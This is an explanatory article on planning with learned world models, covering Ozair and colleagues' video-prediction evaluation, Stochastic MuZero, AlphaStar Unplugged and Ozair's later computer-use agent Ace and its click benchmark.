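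Ozair and colleagues compared this model with a deterministic network that predicts one next frame and with several variational autoencoders (VAEs) that use continuous variables instead of codes. They trained each VAE to reach an image quality of either 25 or 33 decibels. The higher level allows about a sixth of the squared error of the lower one.

For each test episode, a model saw the first 16 frames and generated 1,000 continuations. The score was the error of the best one:

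min over samples s of Σ ‖s(t) − G(t)‖²

Here G(t) is the real frame at time t, and the sum runs from the end of the opening frames to a target step no later than step 128. Ozair and colleagues averaged this sum over the test episodes, and a lower score is better.

The deterministic network did much worse than all the other models. When several futures are possible, it predicts their average, which may resemble none of them. The measure also favours models that can make many different guesses. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25. A single random guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, but the best of 1,000 such guesses almost certainly has an error of 0. This advantage is reasonable for a planner that needs to consider distinct futures, but the gap doesn't show that a typical sample from the other models was more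 accurate.

The continuous VAEs showed a trade-off between sharp images and good long-range prediction. Ozair and colleagues describe their model as "competitive" on both. In their introduction, they go further and claim it gave the best results of all the planning models they compared. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on, and the experiment didn't use any of these models for planning.

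Taking the best of 1,000 samples is also a weak test of whether a model gives each future the right probability. A future that the model gives a 1% probability has a 99.996% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so the model would get nearly the same score if it gave that future 50%. Neutral search, however, weights each outcome by its probability. Like the reconstruction loss, the measure also weights all pixels equally, so a mistake about a distant apple barely changes the score.

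### Why the maze model could not simply be searched

The abstract states that the approach "scales to DeepMind Lab", but the paper supports this only with prediction results and reports no rewards from playing there.

The 512³² possible combinations of codes at each step would have made planning much harder. To generate video, the model only has to draw one combination at a time, but a tree search has to return to the same outcome repeatedly to work out how to respond to it. Suppose the most likely option for each of the 32 codes has a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The most likely combination then has a probability of 0.9³², or about 3%. If each option's probability is 50% instead, the combination's probability falls to about one in four billion. Almost every simulation would then start a new branch, and the search would provide very little information about what to do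 after any of them.

Applying the chess rule for selecting codes would also require finding the combination with the largest p / (N + 1), and no computer can list all 512³² combinations. The search could instead choose the 32 codes one at a time, but looking five steps ahead would then take 160 levels of codes as well as five levels of actions.

Many of these branches would differ only in unimportant visual details, so grouping similar outcomes could help. Rezende and colleagues proposed a model that sorts outcomes into a few clusters and branches only over the clusters. They warned that the model might need unrealistically many clusters if the images contain many distracting details.

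The robot planner in *Vector-Quantized World Model* searches over codes for camera images, but its task is simpler because it only looks for the shortest path to a goal image. In the robot tests, it planned once per episode and relied on its controller after that, so it didn't have to prepare a different plan for each possible outcome.

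## Later algorithms and Ozair's move to computer-use agents

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, introduced Stochastic MuZero, DeepMind's successor to the 2021 method. It shares two authors with the 2021 paper, Ioannis Antonoglou (first author) and Ozair (third).

### What Stochastic MuZero changed

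| | 2021 method in chess | Stochastic MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recorded human games | The agent's own games |
| Training order | Codes first, then the transition model | Everything together |
| Codebook | Learned, with thousands of combinations | Fixed, with 32 codes |
| Choice of code in the search | Highest score | Random draw at the predicted probabilities |
| Opponent's moves | Represented by codes | Actions in the tree |

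Stochastic MuZero splits each step of the game in two. The agent's action first leads to an afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted but before the environment has responded. In backgammon, this is the board after one player moves and before the other rolls the dice. A chance outcome then turns the afterstate into the next state. The 2021 transition model already had a separate hidden state between an action and its outcome, so the afterstate is largely a new name for that state. One small difference is that Stochastic MuZero predicts a reward only after the chance outcome.

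The training changed more. Schrittwieser's blog post, also called *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, gives the loss that the algorithm adds to MuZero's usual one:

Σ l^Q(z_{t+k}, Q_k) + Σ l^σ(c_{t+k+1}, σ_k) + β Σ ‖c_{t+k+1} − cᵉ_{t+k+1}‖²

Each sum runs over the model's unrolled steps. The first term trains Q, the predicted value of an afterstate, towards a target z. The second trains σ, the predicted probabilities of the codes, towards the code c that the encoder assigned to the real outcome. The third is the commitment loss, where cᵉ is the encoder's raw output.

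With no reconstruction term in the loss, the encoder learns which differences between outcomes help the model predict rewards, values and good actions. It can therefore give different codes to outcomes that look alike but differ in value, which the 2021 method's two-stage training couldn't ensure. However, the meaning of a code may shift while the rest of the model is still learning to use it.

The codebook is also simpler. Each code is a one-hot vector of 32 numbers, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. If the encoder outputs x, its squared distance from code i is ‖x‖² − 2xᵢ + 1, so the nearest code is the one with the largest xᵢ. The codes are fixed, so the moving averages of the 2021 method are unnecessary.

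Thirty-two codes are just enough for 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid and merges equal ones. After each slide, the game adds a 2 or a 4 to one of the empty cells, so a grid of 16 cells allows at most 32 possible additions. An agent with a camera would face far more outcomes, and many would have to share a code. Joint training should help the agent distinguish the outcomes that matter, but 32 codes may still be too few.

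The search samples each code from σ, as in the 2021 paper's neutral setting but without the quasi-random rule. It has no adversarial setting, and backgammon doesn't need one because the opponent's moves are ordinary actions in the tree. In Mononofu's pseudocode, the search reverses the sign of a value when it belongs to the other player. The codes then only have to represent the dice, which avoids the difficulty of making one code cover both a random roll and a deliberate reply. But the agent again has to see the opponent's moves, so backgammon tests the codes only on chance.

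### Go, backgammon and 2048

In Go, where nothing is random, Stochastic MuZero played as well as MuZero. Its model learned to put all the probability on one outcome, so the chance nodes didn't weaken its play.

In backgammon, the model learned to use 21 outcomes, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice (6 doubles and 15 pairs of different numbers). It didn't use duplicate codes for the same roll, even though its loss doesn't directly prevent this.

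The program also beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong setting of a conventional backgammon program, with a much smaller search. GNUbg looks three plies (individual moves) ahead. With about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 rolls between turns, it searches 20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20, or about 3.5 million positions. Stochastic MuZero runs 1,600 simulations per move under the settings in Mononofu's pseudocode. Unlike the neutral agents in the chess matches, it played better with more simulations.

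The 2048 result is harder to judge. Schrittwieser wrote that the best earlier programs relied on knowing the game's rules, and that Stochastic MuZero achieved "superior performance" without them. In the paper's abstract, the claim is only that the algorithm "matched or exceeded the state of the art" across a set of games that included 2048 and backgammon.

Guei (2023), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, puts its average at about 510,000 points and calls this comparable to other strong learning programs. Guei's own program averages 625,377, about 23% more, and reaches the 32,768 tile in 72% of games. An earlier program by Jaśkowski reached that tile in up to 70%. "Superior" therefore looks too strong for the score, though getting close to the specialised programs with a learned model was an achievement.

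The comparison with MuZero matters more for the idea behind the 2021 paper. Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero at 2048. That game has no opponent, so an adversarial assumption can't explain part of the gap, though it could in chess.

The result took a lot of training. Mononofu's settings for 2048 specify 20 million training batches of 1,024 examples, 50 times as many examples as the 2021 chess models were trained on in their standard runs. The network is small, with 10 layers, and each move gets 100 simulations.

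Games with hidden information seem to need more than chance nodes. Schrittwieser wrote that hidden cards can look like chance to an agent and that the algorithm can handle them, but the pseudocode's settings for Leduc poker, a very small poker game, add a second network that learns the average of the agent's past strategies. A poker player has to stay unpredictable, because an opponent can exploit anyone who always bets on good cards and folds bad ones. Chance nodes can represent the cards the agent might be facing, but they don't make its own play unpredictable.

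### StarCraft II, with search but no codes

Ozair's next work on planning again used recorded human games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning based on StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. The data came from about 1.4 million games, more than 30 years of play, between players in the top 22% of the rankings. Ozair was one of seven authors who contributed equally.

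StarCraft II resembles single-player chess in that the opponent's unknown strategy is the main source of randomness. It is also partially observable, since players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough. But the MuZero agents in this benchmark had no codes. Their model computed each hidden state from the previous one and the agent's action alone:

h_{k+1} = L(h_k, a_k)

After the collapse of single-player MuZero in chess, one might expect search with such a model to do harm. In StarCraft II it helped.

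| Agent | Searches while playing? | Elo rating | Wins against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with MCTS | Yes | 1578 | 95% |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | No | 1563 | 97% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | No | 1548 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned imitation | No | 1485 | 95% |
| MuZero Supervised | No | 1425 | 92% |
| Imitation | No | 1380 | 88% |

MuZero Supervised learns to predict the human players' actions and the results of their games. Adding search while it plays raises its rating by 153 points, which corresponds to winning about 71% of games against the version without search. With search, it leads the best actor-critic agent by only 15 points, which corresponds to winning about 52% of games. Mathieu and colleagues trained most configurations only once, so a lead this small could easily be noise. Actor-critic agents use value estimates to improve their policy during training,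 so they need no search and choose their actions faster.

Search may have been safer here because it was more constrained. The agent chooses from roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so the search considered only a sample proposed by the imitation policy. It chose only the action type and the delay before the next action, and left the remaining details, such as the target, to the imitation policy. Steps are also short. A typical game lasts 11 minutes and has about 1,250 steps for each player, so one step covers around half a second, and an opponent can do much less to upset a plan in that time than in a whole chess move.

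Sampling actions from a policy is also an alternative to VQPure. Unlike VQPure, it reduces the number of actions at the root of the tree as well, but it depends on the policy proposing a good action.

Mathieu and colleagues got poor results when they used search during training. They first tried the full method that had done so well on recorded Atari games, in which the policy learns from the actions that search favors. The policy soon collapsed to a few actions whose values the model overestimated. They then tried a single round of training a new policy on the actions that search had chosen and searching again with that policy. The second search played worse than the new policy did on its own. They suspect that search picks actions that are rare in the data, where the value estimates are too high. These results make it less likely that the Atari method would have improved the 2021 chess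 agents, at least the ones that couldn't see their opponent's moves.

None of the offline agents came near the 2968 rating of the final version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's earlier StarCraft program. That version had learned by playing, with several orders of magnitude more computing power.

### Later planners

Other researchers have used Stochastic MuZero's search tree. Guei combined it with Gumbel MuZero, a variant that can learn from very few simulations per move, and greatly reduced the computation needed to train a neural network for 2048. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-based version of the same combination.

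L-MAP, a planner from 2025, is closer to the untested parts of the 2021 paper. It plans in stochastic environments by searching over codes that each represent several consecutive actions, much as VQJumpy would have done. This similarity doesn't show that the 2021 paper influenced L-MAP.

### From DeepMind to General Agents

Ozair later left DeepMind. He also worked at Tesla, according to a summary of Berman's video *The Fastest "Computer Control" Agent I've Ever Seen*. He then founded General Agents with William Guss, a former OpenAI researcher, and became its chief executive. The company's product, Ace, operates a desktop computer with the mouse and keyboard.

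General Agents' launch page, *Ace*, describes a model that chooses clicks and keystrokes based on the screen and a written prompt. Software specialists and other experts trained it on more than a million tasks. In huerne's Hacker News thread, also titled *Ace*, Ozair wrote that the training staff "simply record their screens and mouse+keyboard events" and that the company turns the recordings into data for behaviour cloning, or training a model to copy recorded actions.

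Like the 2021 method, Ace learns from records of what people did. The chess players had been playing for their own reasons, but General Agents had its staff make recordings specifically for training, so it could choose what to record. Ozair offered to train custom agents for little-known business software in the same way.

Ace has many more actions to choose from than the chess agents, which had a few thousand encoded moves. A screen of 1280 × 800 pixels has more than a million places to click, not counting keyboard input. VQPure was designed for problems with action spaces this large.

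The largest difference is in planning. Neither the launch page nor Ozair's comments in the thread mention any search over future outcomes. As described, Ace is more like the imitation agent used as an opponent in the chess matches than like VQHybrid. The smaller Ace model also takes about a third of a second to choose an action, which doesn't rule out a short search but would make a long one difficult.

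In his comments about Ace, Ozair discusses its training data and its use with specialised software, but doesn't connect it to his planning research or to artificial general intelligence. Any such link is an inference from the order in which he did the work.

General Agents tested Ace on its own benchmark, *showdown-clicks* (2025), in which a model gets a screenshot and an instruction and must click in the right place. On the 557 clicks that the company released, the larger Ace model was right 77.6% of the time and took 0.53 seconds per click. OpenAI's Operator was right 64.3% of the time and took 6.4 seconds. General Agents acknowledged that the times depend partly on how each company serves its model.

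The accuracy figures need caution too. In *computer use evals are a mess*, Andersonbcdefg got surprising results when testing a Qwen model on the same benchmark, and suspected that scores depend heavily on the prompt, tools and output format. A single click is also much easier than a whole task. If each click independently had a 77.6% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 8% of the time. A working agent can notice and correct some mistakes, so its success rate could be much higher, but the click test doesn't measure this.

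Computer-use agents have since improved a great deal. In August 2026, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 complete computer tasks. That score isn't comparable with Ace's click accuracy, but it means Ace's lead over the models of early 2025 is out of date.

By then Project Prometheus, now called Prometheus, had bought General Agents, apparently in June, according to a WIRED report of 26 November 2025 cited in SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025). The price is not public. Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj lead Prometheus, which had reportedly raised $6.2 billion to develop AI for manufacturing products such as computers, cars and spacecraft. Ozair, Guss and a few of their colleagues joined it.

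A General Agents job posting had described its models as VLA models, which researchers mostly use to control robots. SiliconANGLE suggested that this attracted Prometheus, and that its plans probably included industrial robots.
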